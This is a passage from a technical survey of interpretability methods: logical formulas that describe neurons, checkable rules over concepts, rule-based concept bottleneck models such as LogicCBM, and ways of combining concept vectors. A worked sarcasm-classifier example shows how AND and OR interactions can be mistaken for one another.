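The choice of threshold can also turn an OR into an AND. For example, we can treat the logit of each invented sarcasm detector as a neuron. The conjunctive and additive classifiers both give 3 for sentences with both concepts. For sentences with only one, the conjunctive classifier gives −1.5 and the additive one gives 0.5. A threshold of 0 therefore gives the formula "positive wording AND bad situation" for the conjunctive classifier and "positive wording OR bad situation" for the additive one, but a threshold of 1 gives the AND formula for both. So a method that uses only the strongest activations can make an additive neuron seem to require both concepts.

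La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, instead divide a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and find a formula of up to three concepts for each. They tested this on the last layer of a ResNet-18, where the formulas for the lowest range had a mean IoU of 0.27 and those for the highest had 0.09.

The formulas for the lowest range had the highest IoU values but gave almost no information about the neurons. Many were lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas appeared for many neurons. La Rosa and colleagues then ran the search on untrained networks and got this kind of formula in every range, so they concluded that the search defaults to such formulas when activations are effectively random. In the trained network, 93% of the neurons they checked had such a formula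 in the lowest range and 37% in the second, but almost none did in the upper three.

The upper activation ranges were more useful. One neuron responded to streets at several levels, and to streets in more specific surroundings at higher activations. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. When judged across all ranges, about 85% of neurons were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective, and a neuron with five formulas also has more chances to look inconsistent.

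Clustering does not fully solve the problem with the two sarcasm detectors. With three ranges, each detector has one range for sentences with neither concept, another for sentences with exactly one concept, and a third for sentences with both. Only the activation values differ between the detectors, so the user should report them along with the formulas.

La Rosa and colleagues also measured how closely the formulas match where neurons fire. For formulas of up to three concepts at the original 0.5% threshold, the mean IoU was 0.08. On average, the formula was true at only 15% of the pixels where the neuron fired, and the neuron fired at 18% of the pixels where the formula was true. Part of this mismatch may be harmless, since a neuron that reliably detects beds might fire only near the middle of each bed. But the overlap is too low to treat a formula as a complete description of a neuron.

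### Does beam search miss better formulas?

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, within certain limits. It calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and drops the partial formula and all its extensions if another formula is sure to score higher. They set the maximum length at three concepts, partly because long formulas don't help readers. With no limit on length, the best possible IoU would approach 1.

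With 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin compared their search with beam searches that keep five candidates, one of which uses a shortcut from the 2023 clustering paper. The shortcut estimates each formula's IoU from the sizes and outlines of the concept masks and calculates the exact value only for promising formulas.

| Search | Formulas scored exactly | Time per neuron |
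|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 53,775 | 99 minutes |
| Beam search with the 2023 shortcut | 43 | 1.7 minutes |
| Beam search with the new estimates | 27 | 2.1 minutes |
| Guaranteed search | 47 | 96 minutes |

At these speeds, processing a layer of 512 neurons one at a time would take about 34 days with the guaranteed search and 15 hours with the 2023 shortcut.

Beam search found a different formula from the guaranteed search for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Where the formulas differed, the guaranteed search improved the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. In DenseNet-161, 27% of the differing formulas had exactly the same IoU. For most purposes, beam search is good enough, and the extra time for the guaranteed search would be better spent on held-out data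 and controls.

Formulas with the same IoU can differ in meaning. One beam search result was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No photograph in the dataset showed a ball pit in a dining room, so there was no evidence for this. The guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't imply this and fits equally well. IoU can't distinguish the two formulas, so the user has to check that the dataset contains examples for every part of a formula, just as an interaction test needs examples in all four groups.

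### Masks drawn by a model

Drawing concept masks by hand is expensive, and annotators can be inconsistent. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the annotators with a segmentation model, which marks the parts of an image that match a list of words. The user can choose any words and images.

They first tested this on a scene network and photographs that already had human masks. In the highest of five activation ranges, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. The test compared each set of formulas with the masks used to find it, so the higher score doesn't show that the model's masks were more accurate. In that range, only 56% of the concepts in the two sets of formulas matched. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", but the model also often labelled vertical tanks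 as arcade machines.

The method is most useful when no suitable masks exist. For a network that identifies bird species, La Rosa and Gilpin compared formulas based on bird photographs and the model's masks with formulas based on everyday photographs and human masks. In the highest range, the mean IoU was 0.077 with the model's masks and 0.052 with the human ones. The everyday photographs produced explanations such as "pool table". In a study, 100 participants rated the relevance of the bird formulas at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for those from everyday photographs. These results support the advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues to use images like those in the network's training data, but relevance ratings don't show that a formula is correct.

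The user can also add missing concepts. One neuron had the formula "trade name", although its images showed shop windows. After La Rosa and Gilpin added words for shops and shop windows, the search included them in the formula and the IoU rose. A held-out test is more important when the user adds words after looking at the images, because the user can keep adding words until a formula fits those images.

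### The CoSy evaluation

IoU measures how well a formula fits labelled examples. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) instead tests a neuron's description by generating new images from it, running them through the network and comparing the neuron's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its scores, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image. A useless description should score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

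They checked the test on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are the names of their classes. In four networks, correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested three description methods on neurons in the second-to-last layers of six networks:

| Method | Kind of description | Range of mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | logical formula, here limited to one concept | 0.73–0.96 |
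| CLIP-Dissect | word from a list | 0.78–0.95 |
| MILAN | free text | 0.44–0.65 |

Kopf and colleagues did not include the method of Mu and Andreas in this comparison. INVERT can build formulas with AND, OR and NOT, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to single concepts. It also chooses its descriptions to maximise AUC on labelled images, which may have given it an advantage. The results therefore show that some methods can find good single concepts for neurons, but not whether combinations describe neurons better.

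CoSy would need changes to test combinations. If a neuron fires for both rivers and swimming pools, the description "rivers" could still score close to 1, because CoSy would generate only pictures of rivers. For an OR, a user could generate images of each concept separately and check that both activate the neuron. For an AND, the user would need images with both concepts, with each concept alone, and with neither, as in an interaction test. Users should inspect the images, because a generator may not follow a prompt such as "a lake that is not blue".

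### Concepts spread over several neurons

A formula for one neuron can't describe a concept that the network represents by several neurons together. Zhang and colleagues looked for such concepts in the tokens that activate two SAE features at once. They chose 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For 37 of these pairs, a short rule described the shared tokens well. For example, one feature fired for ancient peoples and places, another fired for words such as "archaic" and "vintage", and both fired for words about ancient times.

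The rule was the obvious shared meaning of the two features in only 14 of the 37 pairs. In 7 pairs, the features seemed to have nothing in common, although their shared tokens formed a clear concept. A user therefore has to look at the inputs for which both features fire, rather than just join their descriptions with AND.

### From firing to the answer

A formula describes when a neuron fires, but the neuron's effect on the answer depends on what later layers do with its activation. Suppose a sarcasm detector has two neurons in its penultimate layer. One outputs 1 for "positive wording AND bad situation" and the other outputs 1 for "positive wording OR bad situation". Otherwise they output 0. Depending on the weights of the last layer, the same two neurons can produce either of the invented classifiers:

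conjunctive classifier: −2 + 4.5 · AND + 0.5 · OR

additive classifier: −2 + 2.5 · AND + 2.5 · OR

These formulas give the same logits as before for sentences with both concepts, one or neither. The interaction contrast is the AND neuron's weight minus the OR neuron's weight, which is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Finding a neuron that is active only when both concepts are present therefore doesn't prove that the concepts interact in the model's answer.

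In the penultimate layer, the user can read a neuron's direct effect from its weights. The "nobody" neuron in the language network has weights of −0.117 for "implies", −0.053 for "neither" and 0.047 for "contradicts". If its activation rises by 10 and nothing else changes, those logits change by −1.17, −0.53 and 0.47. In earlier layers, the user has to intervene, for instance by setting the neuron's activation to 0 and seeing how the output changes.

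Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof of causation, or the lack of one as proof that the network ignores a concept. Their formulas describe neurons in an existing network without replacing any part of its calculation, unlike rules that compute the answer from concepts.

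## Writing and learning rules over concepts

A rule can connect concepts directly to a model's answer, for example "if a sentence describes a bad situation in positive words, the model labels it sarcastic". A user can write such a rule and check whether an existing model follows it, or train a new model that uses rules to produce its answers.

### A language for checkable rules

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language called Con_spec for writing rules about image classifiers. It has two basic statements about an image x:

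- predict(x, c) is true if the classifier assigns x to class c.
- A > B is true if concept A is more strongly present in x than concept B.

The user combines these with AND, OR and NOT. An arrow stands for "if … then", so the rule

predict(x, truck) → wheels > ears

means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears.

In the language, the shorthand hasCon(x, A) means that concept A is present. It is true if A is stronger than every other concept on a list, so the user doesn't have to choose a threshold for each concept. Taken literally, though, hasCon can never be true of two concepts at once, because each would have to be stronger than the other. In practice, Mangal and colleagues therefore restrict the list to concepts that are irrelevant to the image.

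They measure the strength of a concept with the help of CLIP, a vision-language model that represents pictures and captions as points in the same space and places matching ones close together:

1. Write several captions for the concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object".
2. Run the captions through CLIP and average the results to get a direction for the concept.
3. Fit a linear map that converts the classifier's activations into CLIP's representations of the same images.
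4. For each image, compute the cosine similarity between the converted activations and the concept's direction.

This needs no labelled examples of the concept, but the map is only approximate. In a test with a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, the map explained 79% of the variance in CLIP's representations of new images. The classifier mistook one plane for a ship, and its converted activations were closest to "ship", although CLIP recognised the plane. Mangal and colleagues cite this as a sign that the two spaces don't match exactly. It is also somewhat reassuring, because the converted activations are supposed to reflect the classifier's representation of the image, not CLIP's.

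### What the check establishes

The simplest way to check a rule is to count how often it holds for a set of photographs. Mangal and colleagues used human labels to write 522 comparisons, such as "wheels > wings" for trucks. Nearly all the truck comparisons held for most test images, except those involving "text".

A formal check covers every point in a region of the activation space, including points that no test image has produced. A solver program searches the region for a counterexample, such as a point that the classifier would label "truck" although ears are at least as strong as wheels. If there is none, the rule is proven for that region. The search took at most a few seconds per rule because only one linear layer followed the chosen activations, so both conditions were linear inequalities.

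Choosing the region is the difficult part. Mangal and colleagues started with a box that bounded each activation by its lowest and highest values among the images assigned to a class. This box contains many points that no photograph would produce. For example, if two trucks have the activations (1, 5) and (5, 1), the box also contains (1, 1) and (5, 5). A counterexample at one of those corners may be irrelevant to real trucks.

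Smaller boxes, drawn around groups of images that activated similar neurons, led to smaller violations. But some of these boxes satisfied every rule only because they contained a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

Even a proven rule is about wheels and ears only if the concept directions match what people mean by those words. The rule also doesn't show what caused the classifier's answer. A classifier that recognised trucks by the road beneath them could still satisfy "truck → wheels > ears" if its activations also represented the wheels.

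### A rule for sarcasm

Con_spec allows any measure of concept strength, so a user could apply it to text with concept vectors fitted from example sentences. A rule for the sarcasm detectors would be

hasCon(x, positive wording) AND hasCon(x, bad situation) → predict(x, sarcastic)

where hasCon compares each concept only with irrelevant ones, such as "recipe" and "football".

Both the conjunctive and the additive classifier obey this rule, because both flag sentences that have the two concepts. To tell them apart, the user also needs the reverse:

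predict(x, sarcastic) → hasCon(x, positive wording) AND hasCon(x, bad situation)

The conjunctive classifier obeys this rule too, but the additive one breaks it by flagging "Lovely, the train is early".

A classifier can obey both rules even if the concepts don't interact. The additive classifier with the logit −6 + 4.5p + 4.5n does, since its logit is −6 with neither concept, −1.5 with one and 3 with both. The two rules are enough for a user who only wants to know which sentences the detector flags. To find out whether the detector combines the concepts or adds up the evidence from each, the user needs the interaction contrast.

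### Queries in fuzzy logic

A rule can also have a degree of truth. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) queries image classifiers with Logic Tensor Networks, a framework in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1. As in TCAV, the user fits a linear classifier for each concept at one layer, and the linear classifier's output for an image is the concept's truth value. Fuzzy versions of the logical operators then combine these values. One common version of AND multiplies them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

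Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used 150 images of each concept to query GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Across 3,000 images, the rule "horse-like AND striped → zebra" had a truth value of 0.98. The network also labelled a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra.

To change this, they added the rule "horse-like AND striped AND NOT black-and-white → NOT zebra". The rule's truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of retraining with the rule as a goal. The truth value of "zebra" for the quagga fell to 0.08, while that of "horse-like AND striped" was 0.97. This looks like a convenient way to correct a model, though the user has to repeat any earlier queries because the retrained network is a different model.

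A high truth value can also be misleading, because an "if … then" rule counts as true whenever its condition is false. If only 2% of the images showed striped, horse-like animals, a network that never predicted "zebra" would still score about 0.98 on a plain average. This probably didn't happen here, since the quagga rule would then have scored high from the start. It is still a good idea to report the truth value separately for images that meet the condition.

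Fuzzy queries are easier to use than the formal check in Con_spec. They need only a set of images, and a few exceptions just lower the score. But they don't guarantee anything about images outside that set.

### Query languages for networks

*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) applies an idea from databases to neural networks. A database user can look up Anne's salary and can also ask how many salaries are below it. Similarly, a user of a neural network might want to ask more than what it outputs for one input.

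The paper compares two query languages. One treats the network as a function F, and its queries can refer to all possible inputs, for example to check whether the output stays nearly the same whatever the value of the second input. The other treats the network as a graph of neurons and weights, and its queries can find which neurons contribute little to an output or check whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons.

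Neither language refers to named concepts. But in a concept bottleneck model, the inputs of the last stage are concepts, so a user could apply the first language to that stage. The following query isn't among the paper's examples, but it fits the language and asks whether two concepts p and n are additive:

for all p, p′, n and n′: F(p, n) − F(p′, n) − F(p, n′) + F(p′, n′) = 0

This requires the interaction contrast to be 0 between any two values of each concept, including partial values. The additive classifier meets this requirement, but the conjunctive one doesn't.

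Grohe and colleagues' main result is that, for ReLU networks with a known number of layers, the graph language can express every query that the function language can express with linear arithmetic. This result concerns which queries users could write. Evaluating them can be hard, and Grohe and colleagues describe the algorithms for the function language as notoriously complex.

### What a linear last layer cannot represent

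Researchers who train models to answer through rules usually start from the concept bottleneck model, whose last stage is normally a weighted sum of the predicted concepts. Such a sum can't represent XOR. Suppose the answer is "yes" when w₀ + w₁a + w₂b is above 0, where a and b are 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. XOR would require:

- neither concept: w₀ < 0
- only the first: w₀ + w₁ > 0
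- only the second: w₀ + w₂ > 0
- both: w₀ + w₁ + w₂ < 0

Adding the second and third lines gives 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0. Adding the first and last gives 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ < 0. These can't both be true, so no weights work.

A linear layer can represent AND and OR. If a and b are 1 when their concepts are present and 0 otherwise, −1.5 + a + b is above 0 only if both concepts are present, and −0.5 + a + b is above 0 if at least one is. It can therefore flag the same sentences as the conjunctive classifier, but the interaction contrast of its logit is always 0.

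### LogicCBM

Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, give the example of arctic foxes, whose fur is either white or brown depending on their surroundings. To represent such patterns, they insert a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the linear layer. Each unit in this layer, called a logic neuron, receives two concepts and learns which gate to apply to them.

Two concepts can be present or absent in four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 gates. Training requires gates that also accept values between 0 and 1. Vemuri and colleagues therefore use soft versions, such as these:

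| Gate | Formula | Output for a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 0.18 | 1 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 0.92 | −1 |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 | −2 |
| A implies B | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 | 1 |
| NOT A | 1 − a | 0.10 | 0 |

If two independent concepts have probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the probability that exactly one of them is present is 0.74. Each of the 16 formulas is a constant plus multiples of a, b and ab, so they add only the product ab to a linear model. The conjunctive classifier, −2 + 0.5p + 0.5n + 4pn, also has this form, with a weight of 4 on the product pn, which acts as a soft AND.

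Each logic neuron learns 16 weights, one for each gate, that add up to 1. It multiplies every gate's output by its weight and passes on the largest result. The linear layer then adds up the results for each class. The model learns the concepts, gates and class weights together.

Vemuri and colleagues compared LogicCBM with a standard bottleneck model, whose last stage is linear, and with a version whose last stage is a small multilayer network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

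| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Linear | Multilayer | LogicCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 bird species | 312 | 75.20 | 72.63 | 81.13 |
| AwA2 | 50 animals | 85 | 88.81 | 89.15 | 90.04 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 animals, plants and objects | 925 | 55.39 | 65.00 | 68.46 |

LogicCBM was the most accurate on all three, but its lead over the linear version ranged from about 1 to 13 percentage points. On SUN, which contains photographs of more than 500 kinds of scene, the two were equal at about 85%. The multilayer network can also represent XOR, yet it did worse than the linear layer on the birds. Some of LogicCBM's advantage may therefore come from being easier to train rather than from the logic itself.

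In a further test, Vemuri and colleagues removed XOR and seven other gates and kept AND, OR, NOT and the simplest ones. Accuracy on the birds fell to 63.32%, which they take as evidence that a variety of gates matters. But this is also 12 points below the linear version, which has no gates. Forcing concepts into pairs seems to lower accuracy unless the remaining gates make up for it.

### Does it learn the right rules?

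Vemuri and colleagues checked the rules LogicCBM learns by using data whose logic they knew. LogicCBM recovered XOR for two and three inputs. They also generated images of spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders and defined the classes by logical rules, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both". LogicCBM found the correct rules in these experiments and made no errors.

These tests show that the method can find XOR when there are few concepts to choose from. Four shapes form 6 pairs, while the 312 bird concepts form 48,516. The bird model has 250 logic neurons, so it uses at most about 0.5% of these pairs.

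Vemuri and colleagues found that models with randomly chosen pairs of concepts were as accurate as models that learned which concepts to pair, so they used random pairs. If the pairs are drawn uniformly, about a fifth of the bird concepts won't appear in any pair. They suggest two reasons why random pairing still works: the linear layer can adapt to whatever pairs it receives, and there are more logic neurons than the task needs.

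Drawing pairs of concepts at random is convenient for training but a problem for anyone who reads the rules. One rule for the grasshopper sparrow is "mainly grey XOR olive belly", which describes part of how that model recognises the bird. But another random draw would probably not include this pair, and the new model would be about as accurate with different rules. The rule is therefore poor evidence that the combination matters for recognising sparrows.

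A user who suspects that a particular pair of concepts matters, such as positive wording and bad situations, can put it into the layer by hand and train the model several times with different random pairs for the other neurons. If the pair has the same gate and a similar weight after each run, the rule is more credible.

The name of a gate can also be misleading. Suppose a logic neuron gives AND a weight of 0.6 and OR a weight of 0.4. It outputs 0 with neither concept, 0.4 with one and 0.6 with both. Labelling it by its largest weight gives "AND", which suggests a positive interaction, but the contrast is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. Here too, publishing the four outputs is safer than publishing a single label.

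Longer rules are harder to learn. When Vemuri and colleagues stacked logic layers to combine more than two concepts, accuracy on the birds fell from 81.55% with one layer to 77.62% with two and 58.76% with three. The layers also became smaller, from 250 neurons to 125 and 60, which may account for some of the drop.

### Other rule-based models

Logic Explained Networks also express their answers as logical formulas. Vemuri and colleagues describe the method as rounding the concept values in a trained model to 0 or 1 and reading the formulas from a truth table. They trained a Logic Explained Network and a LogicCBM directly on the correct concept labels for birds, so that errors in recognising concepts could not affect the results. LogicCBM was right 64% of the time and the Logic Explained Network 51%.

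The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) builds a new rule for each input using AND, OR and NOT. It has no XOR gate, so it must express XOR as "(A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B)", which gets long with more concepts. Because every input can have its own rule, nobody can read the whole model.

Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, use products of concept probabilities without naming any gates. Their model judges the quality of ultrasound scans of fetuses from 27 concepts, such as whether a plane is symmetrical. A small network gives each yes-or-no concept i a weight ωᵢ. The model then combines all the pairs into one number:

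(sum of ωᵢωⱼcᵢcⱼ over all pairs) / (sum of ωᵢωⱼ over all pairs)

where cᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i. A user can check the weights to see which pairs contributed. In ten random splits of 2,666 images, adding this number raised the average accuracy per class from 65.1% to 66.5%, a small gain given standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.9 points. The last stage is also a multilayer network with 1,024 hidden neurons. It can combine concepts in other ways, so the weights may not show every interaction.

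### Why long rules are brittle

Models that rely on purely logical rules can fail when there are many concepts. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, compared a linear bottleneck model with DCR and with CMR, which learns a fixed list of logical rules and picks one for each input. They tested each model with a full set of concepts and with a small subset. These are the percentages of correct answers, with two alternative rules for CMR:

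| Model | AwA2, 9 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | CUB, small subset | CUB, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.2 | 97.6 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| DCR | 96.6 | 26.0 | 61.5 | 19.8 |
| CMR | 96.5 | 96.4 | 61.0 | 0.5 |

With all 112 bird concepts, CMR did no better than guessing among 200 species. De Santis and colleagues also trained the models on random concept subsets of different sizes, using CUB and another image collection. As the number of concepts grew, the linear model became more accurate and the logical models became less accurate.

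They attribute this to rules that join many concepts with AND, because a single wrong concept makes the whole rule fail. For example, if a rule requires ten concepts and the model recognises each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the model gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 112 concepts, the figure is about 0.3%. A weighted sum that needs only eight of the ten concepts tolerates some errors, so it accepts about 99% of the inputs that have all ten.

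CMR was right 96.4% of the time on AwA2 with 85 concepts, so the number of concepts can't be the whole explanation. If its rules needed all 85 and the errors were independent, it would have to recognise each concept about 99.95% of the time. More likely, the errors occur together. Every image of a species in AwA2 has the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species can get all of its concepts right at once.

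Short rules are much less fragile. With the same 95% accuracy for each concept, a sarcasm rule that needs only positive wording and a bad situation has both concepts right about 90% of the time.

### Rules hidden in the choice of formula

With only nine AwA2 concepts, DCR and CMR did much better than the linear model. Both can use the image itself to build or choose a rule, so information missing from the concepts can still affect the answer. De Santis and colleagues apply the same idea to linear models. Their model learns several weighted sums, and a separate network, the selector, uses the input to choose one. This raised accuracy on AwA2 with nine concepts from 74.2% to 97.3%.

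But such a model can hide an interaction in the selector. Suppose it uses these two formulas to detect sarcasm:

good situations: −2 + 0.5p

bad situations: −1.5 + 4.5p

Each formula is linear, and the interaction comes from choosing between them. Together they give the same logits as the conjunctive classifier for the four kinds of sentence. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box, so the user has to test it separately, for instance by changing only the situation in a sentence and checking whether the selector switches formulas.

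Another version learns formulas from operations that the user allows, such as addition, subtraction and multiplication. Interactions between concepts then appear as products. On a set of maths word problems, it recovered formulas such as N₀ × (N₁ + N₂) almost exactly. On the full set of bird concepts, however, a single formula was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a single weighted sum, so allowing products doesn't guarantee that the search will find useful ones.

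### Which model a rule explains

A rule learned by a new model explains only that model. If a company already uses a sarcasm detector, training a LogicCBM on the same sentences won't show how the detector works, even if both are equally accurate. Adding a logic layer to the detector and training it further doesn't solve this, because the training changes the detector. To examine the detector as it is, the user has to check rules against it or measure its interaction contrasts.

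The user could also train a rule-based model to imitate the detector's answers and measure how often the two agree on new sentences. But the imitation can agree with the detector on most sentences and still have the wrong rule. Suppose 5% of sentences have positive wording and, independently, 5% describe a bad situation. The conjunctive and additive classifiers disagree only about sentences with exactly one of these concepts, so they agree on 90.5% of sentences. Measuring agreement separately for sentences with both concepts, only one and neither would reveal a wrong rule.

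## Combining concept vectors, and when their effects add up

A rule joins concepts after a model has recognised them, but a user can also combine concepts inside a layer by adding their vectors. This raises the question of whether the layer itself represents combinations as sums, so that the vector for "small white bird" is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for "small bird" and "white bird". A separate question is how the rest of the network responds, and whether adding both vectors to the layer's activations changes the output by the sum of their separate effects.

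The two sarcasm detectors show that concept vectors can combine by addition even when their effects don't add up. In both detectors, a sentence with both concepts is represented as (1, 1), the sum of the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the effects add up only in the additive classifier. In the conjunctive one, starting from a sentence with neither concept, adding either vector alone raises the logit by 0.5, while adding both raises it by 5.

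The effects of two concepts can also add up when their vectors don't. Suppose a layer has a third activation that is 1 only if both concepts are present. A sentence with both is then at (1, 1, 1), which is not a weighted sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the rest of the network ignores the third activation and computes −2 + 2.5p + 2.5n, the effects still add up.

### Vectors that add up to the combination

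Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call concept vectors compositional if

R(A with B) = w₁ · R(A) + w₂ · R(B)

where R(A) is the vector for concept A and both weights are positive. Many vectors fail this test. The blog DebugML shows vectors for "white bird" and "small bird" that each pick out the right photographs, although their sum doesn't pick out small white birds.

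To find out what compositional vectors look like, Stein and colleagues used labelled examples of computer-generated objects in three colours and three shapes, birds in three colours and three sizes, and true and false statements about three topics. They averaged the activations for each concept and subtracted the overall average to get its vector. Two vectors were roughly at right angles when their concepts came from different attributes, such as "red" and "sphere", but not when they came from the same attribute, such as "red" and "blue".

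The second finding follows from subtracting the average. With equal numbers of red, green and blue objects, this makes the three colour vectors add up to zero, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are equally long and equally far apart, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5.

The paper's proof of the first finding treats the vectors for combinations such as "red sphere" as independent random vectors, which are nearly always at right angles in a space with many dimensions. This is a strong assumption, because a network that represents colour is unlikely to place red spheres and red cubes independently. Right angles also don't guarantee that adding a colour vector and a shape vector gives a good approximation of the vector for their combination. If the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes had random vectors, adding the colour and shape vectors would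 explain only about half of the variance between them.

Earlier methods for finding concepts without labels get the angles wrong in one of two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, puts every vector at right angles to every other, including "red" and "blue". Clustering methods allow any angle, even between a colour and a shape. Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), the method that Stein and colleagues propose, works in rounds:

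1. Look for a subspace, a slice of the activation space with fewer dimensions, in which the inputs form clear groups. The method alternates between grouping the inputs and adjusting the slice to separate the groups better.
2. Take the centre of each group as a concept vector. One round might find the colours.
3. Remove that slice from all the activations, so that later vectors are at right angles to the ones already found.
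4. Repeat, which might find the shapes next.

The user then names each vector by looking at the inputs that match it best. In bird photographs, CCE found an unlabelled concept, "birds in hands". Adding its vector to the one for "white birds" gave a vector that matched white birds in hands.

The table compares CCE with the best earlier method on each measure. The first measure is the average precision of a linear model that detects a combination from the scores of its two parts. The second is the cosine similarity to the averages from labelled examples.

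| Measure | Vectors | Objects | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising combinations | labelled averages | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| | CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| | best earlier method | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.551 |
| Similarity to labelled averages | CCE | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.804 |
| | best earlier method | 0.745 | 0.719 | 0.686 |

CCE came closest to the labelled averages in all three collections, but on birds and statements it recognised combinations slightly less well than the best earlier method. Even the labelled averages did much worse on those two collections than on the artificial objects, so weighted sums may describe natural data less well.

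On three of four full datasets, classifiers using CCE's concepts were 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate than those using the best earlier unsupervised method. On the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts, they were 0.5 points less accurate. Extracting the concepts from those posts took CCE over two hours, compared with about three seconds for PCA. For most users, the gain in accuracy would hardly justify the extra time unless they need to add the vectors.

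Some combinations have no such sum. Stein and colleagues mention "hot dog", whose meaning doesn't come from "hot" and "dog".

### An early detector based on context

Gong, Bhat and Viswanath (2016), in *Geometry of Compositionality*, used such failures to detect idioms, metaphors and sarcasm. In the sarcastic sentence "I love going to the dentist", for example, "love" doesn't fit the words around it. Their method used word vectors, which are lists of 200 numbers learned so that words from similar contexts get similar lists.

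For each sentence, the method reduces the vectors of the surrounding content words to about three main directions. It then projects the tested word's vector onto the space these directions span, which gives the closest point in that space. The score is the cosine similarity between the word's vector and this projection. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the context spans only the first axis, the projection is (0.6, 0) and the score is 0.6. A low score suggests the word isn't used literally.

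They tried this on six words in tweets, including "love", "nice" and "always". Scores for sarcastic uses were most often between 0.3 and 0.4, and scores for literal uses between 0.4 and 0.5. A simple threshold on the score classified 61 to 79% of uses correctly, depending on the word.

These scores probably helped very little in detecting irony in a dataset of Reddit comments. A classifier with three of them had an F1 score of 0.434, compared with 0.383 for an earlier system with more than 50,000 features. It found 98% of the ironic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were ironic. Other versions found between 75 and 94%, and their precision was still 28 to 29%. A classifier that flagged comments at random would also have about the same precision regardless of how many ironic comments it found.

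The method is mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't explain why another model classifies a sentence as sarcastic, because it doesn't use that model's output.

### AND, OR and NOT for representations

A sum of vectors has no obvious counterpart to OR or NOT. Conceptors, which *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) introduced, have all three logical operations. A conceptor is a matrix computed from the activations for examples of a concept:

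C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here R contains the average product of every pair of activations, I is the identity matrix, and the user chooses α. Multiplying an input's activations by C scales them along each of the examples' main directions by r / (r + α⁻²), where r is the examples' average squared activation in that direction. This factor is close to 1 where the examples have large activations and close to 0 where they have small ones.

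*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applies the operations to language models. OR adds the two R matrices, as if the user had merged the two sets of examples. NOT replaces R with its inverse, so strong directions become weak and weak ones become strong. AND follows from OR and NOT, because "A AND B" is the same as "NOT (NOT A OR NOT B)".

If two concepts have the same main directions and α is 1, an r of 9 gives a factor of 0.9, and an r of 1/9 gives a factor of 0.1.

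| Direction in which activations are large for | Positive wording | Bad situation | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive wording only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| bad situations only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

AND keeps the directions the two concepts share, which is different from keeping inputs that have both concepts. In the layer with only p and n, positive wording and bad situations share no direction. Applying the AND conceptor to a sarcastic sentence at (1, 1) would shrink it to about (0.1, 0.1) and lower the conjunctive classifier's logit from 3 to about −1.9. The OR conceptor would leave it at about (0.9, 0.9), with a logit of about 2.1, so a user who wants to preserve both properties in this layer needs OR.

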